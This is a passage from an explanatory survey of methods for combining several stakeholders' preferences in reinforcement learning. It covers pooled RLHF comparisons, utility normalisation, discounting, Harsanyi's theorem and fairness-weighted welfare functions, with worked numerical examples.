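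A driving task with 28 artificial people and 14 sets of priorities was harder. The method found four to six clusters and matched 90.8% of the comparisons. The two most similar clusters disagreed on only about 4% of them, and two clusters sometimes led to the same policy. A cluster may therefore be a convenient summary rather than a distinct group of stakeholders. The experiments involved no human participants.

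### Inferring interests from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) inferred a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations, then used pairwise comparisons to learn how to weight them. In one test, an agent had to fight a fire and rescue six people from the burning room. After 10 comparisons it saved everyone but neglected the fire, and after 25 it balanced the two tasks as the answers to the comparisons required. Computer programs supplied both the demonstrations and the answers. With real stakeholders, whoever answers the comparisons would decide how much each expert's view counts.

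Behaviour is also ambiguous, because people may help others at their own expense. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two motives with this formula:

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average r of the other group members)

Here rᵢ is agent i's own interest, λᵢ is its level of altruism and Rᵢ is the reward it acts on. An agent is selfish if λᵢ is 0 and benefits from others' losses if λᵢ is negative.

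Suppose a resident acts as if a new park were worth 1, and a neighbour also values the park at 1. The resident might value the park at 1 and be indifferent to the neighbour, or value it at 0.5 and give the neighbour's value a weight λ of 0.5. If someone who gets nothing from the park replaces the neighbour, the first explanation still predicts that the resident will act as if the park were worth 1, but the second predicts 0.5. Observing the resident in both pairings can therefore show which explanation is correct.

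Villin and Dimitrakakis proved a general version of this result. If each agent appears in two groups whose other members behave differently enough, its behaviour determines λ exactly and its own interest up to an added constant. The theorem assumes that agents know one another's interests, apply the same λ to everyone and choose nearly optimally, with a known amount of randomness. Residents who have only just met developers would probably fail the first condition.

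In random games with three players, the best method had an altruism error of 0.024 using several groups and 0.352 using one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The researchers then simulated three mildly antisocial chefs who worked in pairs. They inferred the chefs' interests and replaced one chef with an AI partner at a chosen level of altruism, λ. With observations from all three pairs, the partner behaved almost as if it had been given the chefs' true interests. With an existing method, the partner's intended altruism failed to help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse. That method had inferred the chef's interests incorrectly, so a larger λ gave more weight to the wrong interests.

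This separation provides the information that Mori's weighted sum requires, but it would be hard to achieve in planning meetings, where the same people may always be in the same group.

### What pooling comparisons loses

Fitting a separate reward function for every stakeholder takes a lot of data, so it is tempting to put everyone's comparisons into one model. Developers of language models commonly do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a reward r and assumes:

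probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one option to another depends on the difference between their rewards. The probability of choosing the higher-reward option is 0.73 when the difference is 1 and 0.95 when it is 3. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5 for either option. Because each option has only one reward, the model treats disagreement between two people like inconsistency in a single person.

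*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how a pooled model can select the wrong option. Suppose 70% of residents prefer a new shopping centre to the existing site by 1 unit of utility, and 30% prefer the existing site by 4. The centre changes average utility by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so it does more harm than good. But its supporters choose it 73% of the time and its opponents about 2% of the time, so it wins 51.7% of all comparisons and the pooled model gives it a positive reward. If the opponents disliked it by 100 instead of 4, it would still win 51.2%.

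People can express only limited strength of feeling by choosing between two options. Someone who rejects an option 98% of the time has almost no way to register a stronger objection. Under a simplifying assumption about the data, Aouad and colleagues showed that the pooled model weights people in proportion to the variability of their answers, p(1 − p). Someone who is evenly divided has a variability of 0.25, while someone who chooses one side 95% of the time has about 0.05, so the undecided person counts about five times as much.

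Their alternative, the sign estimator, is fitted only to predict which option wins each comparison. In simulations based on real survey respondents, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. Its guarantee requires people's utilities to be symmetrically distributed around the average. In the shopping-centre example they are not, and the sign estimator would also choose the centre because it wins more than half the comparisons.

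Pooling can fail the majority as well. With enough comparisons, a sufficiently flexible Bradley–Terry model ranks options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins with a Borda score of 7, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, even though three of the five people prefer blue. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable over options with deep support. A designer may reasonably want that for a public park, but should choose it deliberately.

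The blue supporters could also change the result by falsely claiming to rank green above red, which would make the scores 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of strategic labelling among the likely weaknesses of RLHF, along with dissatisfied majorities and the loss of rare but important preferences.

Even honest stakeholders can have unequal influence if they answer different numbers of questions. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes an experiment in which one party supplied twice as many comparisons as the other. Pooling the answers gave that party twice the weight and changed the winner. Collecting more data in the same proportions did not correct the mistake. A developer with paid staff could easily answer more questions than a residents' group. The designer should therefore limit or reweight the answers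 by stakeholder.

A pooled score reveals little about such conflicts. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar gaps between the better and worse answers whether or not people agreed about them, even when the training data included every person's label instead of only the majority's. The simplest precaution is to record which stakeholder made each comparison, so that designers can fit separate reward functions later.

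### Why preferences do not fix a scale

Separate reward functions still have no common unit. A positive affine rescaling, which multiplies a reward by a positive number and adds a constant, leaves all of that stakeholder's choices the same, including choices between gambles. No question to stakeholder 3 alone can therefore establish whether the returns from policies P, Q and R are 1, 3 and 4 or 10, 30 and 40. Multiplying them by 10 gives:

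| Policy | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Q | 8 | 6 | 30 | 44 | 1,440 | 6 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 40 | 48 | 640 | 4 |

The sum now selects R instead of P, and the maximin rule selects P instead of R, although nobody's preferences have changed. The maximin rule gives stakeholder 3 the worst of the three policies because the larger numbers make that stakeholder look well off under all of them.

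Q still has the largest product, since multiplying one stakeholder's returns by 10 multiplies every product by 10. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents this as a practical advantage of the Nash rule, because designers do not have to tune the relative sizes of the rewards. But the product depends on where each scale starts. If stakeholder 3's original returns each rise by 10, to 11, 13 and 14, the products become 1,100, 624 and 224, so the rule selects P instead. Measuring gains from a disagreement point removes this problem if the parties can agree on what would happen without a deal.

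The Bradley–Terry model converts how often people choose an option into a difference in reward, but this does not give stakeholders a common unit, because the difference also depends on how consistently they answer. Suppose two stakeholders care equally about a park. One answers carefully and chooses it 95% of the time, which implies a reward difference of 2.9. The other answers at random half the time and so chooses it 72.5% of the time, which implies a difference of only 1.0. Adding their separately fitted rewards would count the careful stakeholder about three times as much. Inferring rewards from behaviour has the same weakness when the size of the rewards depends on an assumed amount of randomness.

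Some economists have objected to any comparison of utilities between people, an objection that *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) traces to Robbins in 1935. A designer who accepts this objection can use a rule that needs only rankings, such as a vote over candidate policies. A designer who adds stakeholders' returns or looks for the smallest return is comparing utilities, even if they don't document it.

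### Normalising by range or variance

Normalisation replaces the arbitrary units with a stated convention. The two most common formulas are:

range: (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return)

variance: (return − mean return) / standard deviation

Range normalisation gives every stakeholder 0 for the worst policy and 1 for the best. Variance normalisation gives everyone's returns the same spread around the mean. Both remove the effect of multiplying stakeholder 3's returns by 10:

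| Scale | Sum for P | Sum for Q | Sum for R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original returns | 21 | 17 | 12 | P |
| Stakeholder 3 × 10 | 30 | 44 | 48 | R |
| Range, with or without × 10 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.00 | P |
| Variance, with or without × 10 | 1.07 | 0.27 | −1.34 | P |

Range normalisation prevents a stakeholder from dominating the total by reporting enormous numbers, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees* notes. However, it assumes that the move from the worst to the best policy matters equally to everyone. Someone who would lose a home and someone who would lose a parking space both have a range of 1. Vineis and colleagues say their scale of 0 to 1 involves no loss of generality. That is true of each reward function alone, but the scale is a substantial assumption when a rule combines several of them.

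The range also depends on which policies are on the list. Adding a policy S with returns of 0, 0 and 1 extends the ranges of stakeholders 1 and 2 down to 0, even though P dominates S. This makes their differences between P and Q smaller on the common scale. The sums become 2.00 for P, 2.07 for Q and 1.80 for R, so Q wins. Stakeholder 3, who prefers Q to P, would therefore benefit from proposing S.

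Stakeholders can also misreport their scores for policies in the middle of their range. After S joins the list, stakeholder 1's normalised score for Q is 0.8. If stakeholder 1 reports 0.7 instead, Q's sum falls to 1.97 and P wins again. The normalised scores would not reveal the lie, because stakeholder 1's best policy still scores 1 and its worst 0.

Variance normalisation depends less than range normalisation on a single extreme policy, but more on how often similar policies appear. If S is on the list once, P still wins. If S appears twice, perhaps as two nearly identical plans, Q wins by 5.91 to 5.88 when each return is divided by its stakeholder's standard deviation. Duplicates don't affect range normalisation. To use variance, the designer must decide how much weight to give each candidate policy in the calculation, and that decision can change the result.

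MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) give a well-known argument for variance normalisation. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), they treat each utility function as a vote and show that equal variances give every voter the same chance of changing the winner. The result relies on strong assumptions of ignorance about what the voters want, but in a real dispute the designer usually knows something about who will side with whom. The 2023 paper, which studies cooperation between parties that cannot communicate, also gives a two-player game in which variance normalisation does not work. It does not settle when such methods make every party better off. In the example here, both forms of normalisation select P, the worst of the three policies for stakeholder 3.

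A stakeholder who wants to block one policy can exploit variance normalisation by claiming to be indifferent among all the others. With 100 policies, the normalised gap between the hated policy and the rest is about 10. For a stakeholder who likes half the policies equally and dislikes the other half equally, the gap between the two halves is only 2. Under range normalisation, both gaps would be 1.

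Other conventions have similar effects. Peschl and colleagues divide each expert's reward by the return that the expert's own policy earns, to keep any one answer from having too much influence on the learned weights. A designer could also use this formula to scale returns before adding them. In the original example, dividing each stakeholder's returns by that stakeholder's best return would give P the largest sum, at 2.25. Adding 20 to all of stakeholder 1's returns before dividing would give Q the largest sum, at 2.28 to P's 2.25, although stakeholder 1's preferences would be the same.

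Even the scale of each person's weights can affect the group average. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about housing and another cares equally about housing and parks. If each person's weights add up to 1, the average weights are 0.75 for housing and 0.25 for parks, a ratio of 3 to 1. If the squares of the weights add up to 1 instead, the averages are 0.85 and 0.35, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. Zilberstein and colleagues use both conventions, which are equivalent for one person, and point out that averaging requires using the same convention for everyone.

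A designer can reduce these problems by fixing the list of reference policies before stakeholders report their scores, merging near-duplicates, and recalculating the winner under more than one scale. If the winner changes, the dispute is partly about how much each stakeholder's interests should count, and more data on their preferences won't settle it.

### When stakeholders discount the future differently

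Stakeholders with different discount factors have returns on different scales, even if every reward is scored from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of γ, receiving a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1 / (1 − γ). This return is 10 for a developer with a γ of 0.9 and 100 for a resident with a γ of 0.99. The designer therefore needs to normalise returns instead of the rewards at each step.

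Differences in patience also cause a problem that normalisation cannot solve. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates it with an agent that serves two objectives, work and play. At each step, the agent either plays, which earns 0.5 for the play objective (γ = 0.5), or works, which earns 0.3 for the work objective (γ = 0.9).

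Playing forever gives 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.00, and working forever gives 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.00. If the agent plays once and then works forever, it gets 0.5 from play and 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70 from work. If it plays twice first, it gets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 from play and 0.81 × 3.00 = 2.43 from work.

| Plan | Play's return | Work's return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
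| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It repeats this forever and ends up with a value of 1.00, the lowest in the table.

Always playing has the smallest sum of any plan, but it is the best plan for the play objective, and no other plan Pareto-dominates it. The failure is that the agent ends up with this plan by maximising the sum afresh each day.

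The amount of play in the best plan also depends on the scale. Normalising both returns to a range of 0 to 1 leaves play's return unchanged and divides work's by 3. Playing for three days before starting work then has the highest total, 1.60. The agent would still procrastinate, because after three days of play the best plan would again be to play for three days before starting work.

Pitis proved that this difficulty is general. If stakeholders' discount factors may differ and rewards depend only on the current state and action, no method of combining their preferences can meet all of the following conditions. Each stakeholder's preferences, and the combined preference, must follow the standard rules for choices under risk and be dynamically consistent, which means that tomorrow's choice agrees with today's plan. The combined preference must be indifferent between two options whenever every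 stakeholder is. The method must also work for any set of individual preferences and give every stakeholder some influence.

The central step is short. The conditions imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. For two stakeholders with weights w₁ and w₂, tomorrow's values V₁ and V₂ contribute this amount to today's total:

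w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂

A combined preference with one discount factor γ and the same weights tomorrow would instead contribute:

γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)

The two expressions agree for all values of V₁ and V₂ only if γ₁ and γ₂ both equal γ. The problem does not arise if the stakeholders are equally patient.

Pitis addresses this by letting the weights change over time. After each step, the agent multiplies each stakeholder's weight by that stakeholder's discount factor and divides the result by the combined discount factor. The agent stores only one extra number per objective in its state, so it doesn't need to remember its entire history.

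In the example, both weights start at 1. With a combined discount factor of 1 for simplicity, they become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work after the first day. Playing once more is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, while starting work is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned.

The remedy leaves the combined discount factor open. Pitis calls this a normative question and warns against accepting an answer merely because it seems to work. The remedy also lets the preferences held at the first step determine everything that follows. Suppose the developer has a γ of 0.9 and the resident a γ of 0.99. After 20 steps, the developer's weight relative to the resident's has fallen to about 15% of its initial value. The developer's original preferences justify that decline, but a new developer who arrives at step 20 never agreed to it.

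Pitis suggests gradually replacing the old weights with new ones, so that past preferences lose influence. In one version of the example, the agent's preferences shift over ten steps towards playing once every ten steps. If each step retains 90% of the old weights, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then adopts the new pattern. This plan is worth 3.105 under the preferences at the first step, compared with 3.200 for working forever after the first day. The designer has to decide how much of that value the first stakeholders should give up so that later ones have some influence.

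## Combining returns with a welfare function

Once the stakeholders' returns are on a common scale, the designer needs a rule for combining them. The simplest rule adds them up, with or without weights. Its best-known defence is John Harsanyi's theorem, which Pitis used to analyse discounting. Most alternatives to a sum require the designer either to reject one of the theorem's premises or to deny that the returns measure the utilities added in the theorem.

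### Harsanyi's argument for a sum

The theorem, from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), concerns prospects, meaning options whose outcomes are uncertain. It has three premises:

- Each stakeholder ranks prospects by expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
- The overall ranking, which the designer wants to find, also follows expected utility.
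- If every stakeholder finds two prospects equally good, they are equally good overall.

As Mongin (1994) states the result, overall value must then be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities, plus a constant:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + b

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why the values add up. In a land-use version of their argument, two neighbourhoods each want a park. Under plan A, a coin toss decides whether both get a park or neither does. Under plan B, the toss decides which neighbourhood gets the only park. Each has a 50% chance of a park under either plan, so a neighbourhood that cares only about its own park finds the plans equally good. By the third premise, they are equally good overall. If having no parks counts as 0, this means:

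½W(both) + ½ × 0 = ½W(first only) + ½W(second only)

Doubling both sides gives W(both) = W(first only) + W(second only), so the formula cannot include an extra term that rewards an even distribution.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi's original version even allows negative ones. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk rule these out with a stronger third premise, under which a prospect is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that an unweighted sum is correct only for suitably chosen utility scales.

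The theorem is consistent with choosing any of policies P, Q and R from the first section, whose returns are (10, 10, 1), (8, 6, 3) and (4, 4, 4), depending on the weights. If every stakeholder has a weight of 1, P has the highest weighted sum. If stakeholder 3's weight rises to 4, Q has the highest sum, with 26 against 24 for each of the others. At a weight of 7, R is highest with 36, against 35 for Q and 27 for P. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being leaves the outcome equally good. That principle requires comparing well-being between people, which preference data alone does not allow.

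The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities describe choices under risk and may not measure well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, their utilities add up to 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has 0, the sum is 3.2, even though total well-being is the same. Adding utilities therefore favours the worse off instead of treating every unit of well-being equally.

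Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is largely about words. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead start from a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and assume that it extends to risky prospects in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then implies that outcomes are ranked by a weighted version of the original utilitarian sum.

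For a designer, the objection raises the practical question of whether the returns are utilities in Harsanyi's sense. They qualify only if each stakeholder would be indifferent between, say, a certain return of 5 and a coin toss between 10 and 0. A stakeholder whose utility is the square root of the return would accept a certain 2.5 instead of the toss. If every stakeholder is like that, the theorem supports adding the square roots of the returns, which gives more weight to increases in low returns.

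The opposite mistake is to count the same concern twice. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum essay about a proposal for setting an AI's goals, warns that intuitions about distributing goods may mislead when applied to utility. An extra 1,000 dollars matters less to a rich household than to a poor one, and a good utility function already reflects this. A designer who also adds a preference for equality needs a separate reason for it.

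Other critics reject the premises. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes will prefer plan A to plan B, because under plan A both neighbourhoods end up equally well off. This preference contradicts the third premise. Someone who values fair chances may reject the second premise. If the city can build only one park and both locations are equally good, expected utility gives a coin toss the same value as choosing the first neighbourhood, yet many people would think the toss fairer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace this kind of objection to the economist Peter Diamond.

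Stakeholders may also disagree about the facts, and Pitis notes that the theorem fails when each person uses their own probabilities. Suppose a plan benefits residents only if the city builds a metro line and developers only if it doesn't. If residents think the line is 90% likely and developers think it is 10% likely, both groups will support the plan, but their predictions can't both be right. Greaves cites a related argument that people have authority over their own tastes but not over such predictions. In a simulated environment, the designer can avoid the problem by using the same transition probabilities for everyone, although stakeholders may then dispute the simulator.

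### Two adjustable families

A designer who wants to favour the worse off can choose how strongly to do so. The generalised Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and then weights them:

G = w₁ × lowest + w₂ × second lowest + … + wₙ × highest

The weights on stakeholders' returns are positive and decrease from the lowest return to the highest, so the worst-off stakeholder always gets the largest weight. Equal weights would give the average return, and putting all the weight on the lowest return would give the maximin rule.

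*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) lists three properties that make the function suitable. An outcome scores higher than any outcome it Pareto-dominates, the score does not depend on which stakeholder has which return, and the score rises when a better-off stakeholder gives a worse-off one part of the difference between their returns. For instance, moving one unit from stakeholder 1 to stakeholder 3 in policy Q changes the returns to (7, 6, 4). With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score rises from 4.9 to 5.2.

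| Weights, from lowest to highest return | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.0 | P |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.0 | Q |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 | R |

The other family, α-fairness, comes from research on sharing bandwidth in computer networks. It transforms each return x and adds up the results:

U(x) = x^(1−α) / (1 − α) if α is not 1, and U(x) = ln x if α is 1

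An α of 0 gives the utilitarian sum, an α of 1 gives the Nash rule, and increasingly large values approach the maximin rule. The returns must be positive. The raw α-fair totals are hard to interpret, so the following table converts each one into the return that would give the same total if every stakeholder received it.

| α | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 5.67 | 4.00 | P |
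| 0.5 | 5.96 | 5.46 | 4.00 | P |
| 1 | 4.64 | 5.24 | 4.00 | Q |
| 2 | 2.50 | 4.80 | 4.00 | Q |
| 4 | 1.44 | 4.10 | 4.00 | Q |
| 5 | 1.32 | 3.87 | 4.00 | R |

One way to choose α is to consider how it trades one stakeholder's gains against another's. A small gain for a stakeholder with return x counts in proportion to 1/x^α. If one stakeholder has twice the return of another, a small gain for the worse-off stakeholder counts as much as a gain 2 times as large for the better-off one when α is 1, 4 times as large when α is 2, and 32 times as large when α is 5. Stakeholders may find these trade-offs easier to discuss than α itself.

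The highest-scoring policy changes from P to Q at α ≈ 0.74 and from Q to R at α ≈ 4.4. Near those points, the two leading policies have almost equal scores but give individual stakeholders very different returns. Moving from P to Q lowers stakeholder 2's return by four units and triples stakeholder 3's. Both families also depend on the common scale, except that when α is 1, multiplying one stakeholder's returns by a positive constant does not change the ranking.

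### Yearly rewards, whole episodes or expected returns

The designer must decide whether to apply the welfare function to the rewards at each step, the returns from each episode, or the expected returns over all episodes. The two-car example showed that applying a rule before averaging can give a different result from applying it after. Applying it at every step can give yet another result.

Suppose two groups live under a policy for two years. A compromise gives each group 2 every year. Taking turns gives one group 5 in the first year and the other 5 in the second. The third policy tosses a coin at the start and gives the winner 5 in both years, so the totals are (10, 0) or (0, 10). The Nash rule scores these policies as follows:

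| Policy | Product each year, added up | Expected product of the two-year totals | Product of the expected totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Taking turns | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The yearly version protects people from going without in any year, even if they are compensated later. It suits needs that people can't postpone, such as food or heating. The two-year version allows turn-taking but requires each actual episode to be balanced. The version with expected returns requires only that everyone has good prospects, so it rates the coin toss and turn-taking equally, although the coin toss always leaves one group with nothing.

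Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, call the expected product "expected scalarised returns" and the product of expected returns "scalarised expected returns", which are the field's standard names. Like Rădulescu and colleagues, they recommend scalarised expected returns for policies that run many times. This recommendation assumes that the same people take part in every run. If a city applies the coin-toss policy in 100 districts, residents as a group will do reasonably well on average, but those in districts that lose the toss will receive none of the others' gains.

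These versions also correspond to the objections to Harsanyi. Suppose both groups judge policies by their own expected returns. Each expects 5 from the coin toss and 4 from the compromise, so both prefer the toss. The expected product is nevertheless higher for the compromise, at 16 against 0, so choosing by it goes against a unanimous preference and violates the stronger form of the third premise. The product of expected returns is higher for the toss, in line with that preference, but it values the toss at 25 when each possible result has a value of 0. That violates the second premise, which implies that the toss can be worth no more than the average of its results. A weighted sum avoids both conflicts because it gives no extra value to balanced returns.

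A product and its logarithm rank certain outcomes in the same order, but their averages can rank uncertain outcomes differently. For example, a coin toss between (10, 10) and (1, 1) has a higher expected product than a certain (4, 4), at 50.5 versus 16, but a lower expected logarithm of the product, at 2.3 versus 2.8. A designer who applies the Nash rule to whole episodes therefore has to specify which formula to average.

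### Why ordinary learning methods can fail

Most reinforcement learning relies on a recursion in which the value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The yearly version fits this recursion because the welfare of each year's rewards is a single number that can serve as an ordinary reward.

When a welfare function is applied to whole-episode returns, a policy may need to observe more than the current state. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent's last choice is whether to give one unit to the first stakeholder or the second. A Gini function favours the second stakeholder if the totals so far are (10, 2), and the first if they are (2, 10). The state and available actions are the same in both cases, so a policy that observes only the current state cannot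 choose correctly in both.

The remedy is to add the running totals to the state. The reward at each step is then the increase in welfare:

reward = welfare(totals after the step) − welfare(totals before the step)

Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the welfare of the final totals minus the welfare at the start, so the recursion works again. The state must include one extra number per stakeholder. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proved that, without such an addition, almost no multi-objective task can be expressed as a single reward that depends only on the current step.

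When the welfare function is applied to expected returns, knowing each group's running total is not enough to choose the best action. Suppose the coin has come up heads and the first group has received 5. Whether the policy should give the next 5 to the same group depends on what it would have done after tails. The learner therefore cannot evaluate the heads branch separately and has to improve the policy as a whole.

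The best policy may also need to randomize between actions. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-step problem in which action 1 gives two objectives returns of (1, 4) and action 2 gives them (3, 1). Always choosing action 1 gives a product of 4, and always choosing action 2 gives 3. Choosing action 1 with probability 0.583 gives expected returns of 1.83 and 2.75, whose product is 5.04. If the product were instead calculated for each episode and then averaged, the best policy would always choose action 1.

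### Training agents on an α-fair objective

*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) shows how several agents can learn such an objective together. It builds on heterogeneous-agent trust region learning (HATRL), in which agents with separate policies improve a common objective in small steps. Every agent trains on the same α-fair total, rather than on its own reward plus a fairness bonus.

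Their objective applies the α-fair function to each agent's expected return from a given starting state, adds the results and averages over starting states. If the policy randomises during an episode, this therefore affects the objective only through each agent's expected return. But if the starting map is random, and one map favours residents while another favours developers, the objective rewards balance on each map.

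One round of training has these steps:

1. The agents act under their current policies. For each agent j, the algorithm estimates a value Vⱼ, the expected return from the start, and an advantage Aⱼ, which measures how much better or worse a joint action is for that agent than its usual result.
2. The algorithm combines these into a fair advantage, A₁/(ν + V₁)^α + … + Aₙ/(ν + Vₙ)^α. The small constant ν keeps the denominators positive.
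3. It puts the agents in a random order.
4. The first agent changes its policy to increase the expected fair advantage, with a penalty for moving too far from its old policy. The next agent does the same but takes the first agent's new policy into account, and so on through the list.
5. The agents collect new experience and begin another round.

Dividing by the agent's own value gives the most influence to the agents with the lowest expected returns. Suppose one agent has an expected return of 10 and another has 2, and a joint action would raise the first agent's return by 3 and lower the second's by 1. If ν is small enough to ignore, the fair advantage is 3 − 1 = 2 when α is 0 and about 0.24 when α is 0.5, so training encourages the action in both cases. When α is 1, the fair advantage is 3/10 − 1/2 = −0.2, and training discourages the action.

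Updating in turn prevents the agents from undermining one another's improvements. If two delivery robots both learn at once to yield at a junction, both may stop. If they update in turn, the second can respond to the first's new behaviour. An agent that finds no improvement can keep its old policy, which contributes zero, so in the theoretical version the common objective never falls. Xu and colleagues also proved that the objective converges and that the policies approach an equilibrium.

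At that equilibrium, no agent can raise the common fair objective by changing its policy alone, but an agent might still raise its own return by doing so. A developer free to retrain on its own reward might therefore abandon the policy. The guarantees assume finite sets of states and actions, positive rewards and a fully visible state. The practical algorithms replace the exact calculations with estimates.

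Xu and colleagues tested two practical versions, fair HATRPO and fair HAPPO, which limit the size of each update in different ways. They used the games Common Harvest, where apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them, and CleanUp, where apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river, so agents are tempted to leave that work to others. The researchers compared the fair versions, at α values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with ordinary HATRL, which trains on the sum of rewards, and with FMAPPO, the same group's earlier method, which uses the Nash objective without such guarantees.

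In Common Harvest, the fair versions collected slightly more apples than ordinary HATRL and shared them more equally. A higher α generally led to more equal sharing, except for fair HAPPO at α = 1.5. FMAPPO matched fair HATRPO on both measures. It collected more apples than fair HAPPO but shared them less equally.

The CleanUp results were weaker. A higher α again led to more equal sharing, but the fair versions collected barely more apples in total than ordinary HATRL, and FMAPPO, which lacks the theoretical guarantee, appeared to do better than both. Fair HAPPO with an α of 1.5 had sharp drops in apples during training. The shaded bands in the learning curves show variation within a moving window of training, so they do not show whether the small differences would persist over repeated runs.

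While tuning the algorithms, Xu and colleagues found that performance fell significantly when α was above 1. This happens because the formula gives the poorer agent much more weight as α rises. With values of 10 and 1, the poorer agent has 32 times the richer one's weight at an α of 1.5 and 100,000 times at an α of 5. Training then depends almost entirely on the worst learner, whose estimates may be poor because it has not explored enough. Smaller updates helped only partly. Policy R in the earlier example requires an α above 4.4, so it may be hard to train even though its objective is easy to state.

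### Learning from past records

Experimenting on a city or a health service may be too risky, so the designer may have only records of earlier decisions. *FairDICE* trains a single policy from such a fixed dataset. It maximises the welfare of expected returns, minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour in the data. The penalty is there because estimates are unreliable for actions that rarely appear in the data.

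The method learns one weight per objective along with the policy, so the designer doesn't have to guess the weights or train a separate policy for each possible set. At the best solution, each weight equals the slope of the welfare function at that objective's return. For the Nash rule, this slope is 1 divided by the return, so an objective with half the return of another gets twice the weight.

An ordinary weighted sum does not always identify the best policy, even with the correct learned weights. In the one-step problem with returns (1, 4) and (3, 1), the learned weights are 0.545 and 0.364. Both actions then score 2, so the weighted sum gives the same score to the best mixture, with a product of 5.04, and to always choosing action 2, with a product of 3. Kim, Lee and colleagues proved that with the penalty for departing from the data, the weighted sum and the welfare function lead to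 the same unique policy.

The penalty also biases the new policy toward past decisions. If 70% of the records in that example show action 1, the method chooses it with a probability of 0.66 instead of 0.58, and the first objective's expected return falls from 1.83 to about 1.68. Records from a planning office that usually sided with developers could similarly bias a new policy toward developers, even if the welfare function treated everyone alike.

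In one experiment, an agent moved through a grid of four rooms with three goals, each rewarding a different objective. The dataset contained 300 episodes of random movement. Jain's index measures how equal the returns are. It is 1 when all returns are the same and, with three objectives, 0.33 when one objective gets all of the return.

| Policy | Sum of returns | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement in the dataset | 0.024 | 0.710 |
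| Trained on the sum | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| Trained on the Nash rule | 0.082 | 0.996 |

The Nash policy gave up about 5% of the total return to achieve almost equal returns. Training on the sum of returns raised the total but made returns less equal than random movement did, because the agent mostly went to the nearest goal.

Kim, Lee and colleagues also tested FairDICE on five simulated robot tasks with two objectives each, such as speed and energy use. They compared it with three methods that require weights as an input, trying 30 weight settings for each. In every task, FairDICE matched or exceeded the best Nash score from those settings. On a task with three objectives, which has many more weight combinations to search, its policy was close to or beyond the best trade-offs from 50 sampled settings. The objectives were all features of a robot's movement, so the experiments do not show how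 FairDICE handles records of decisions about people.

### Adjusting a policy after training

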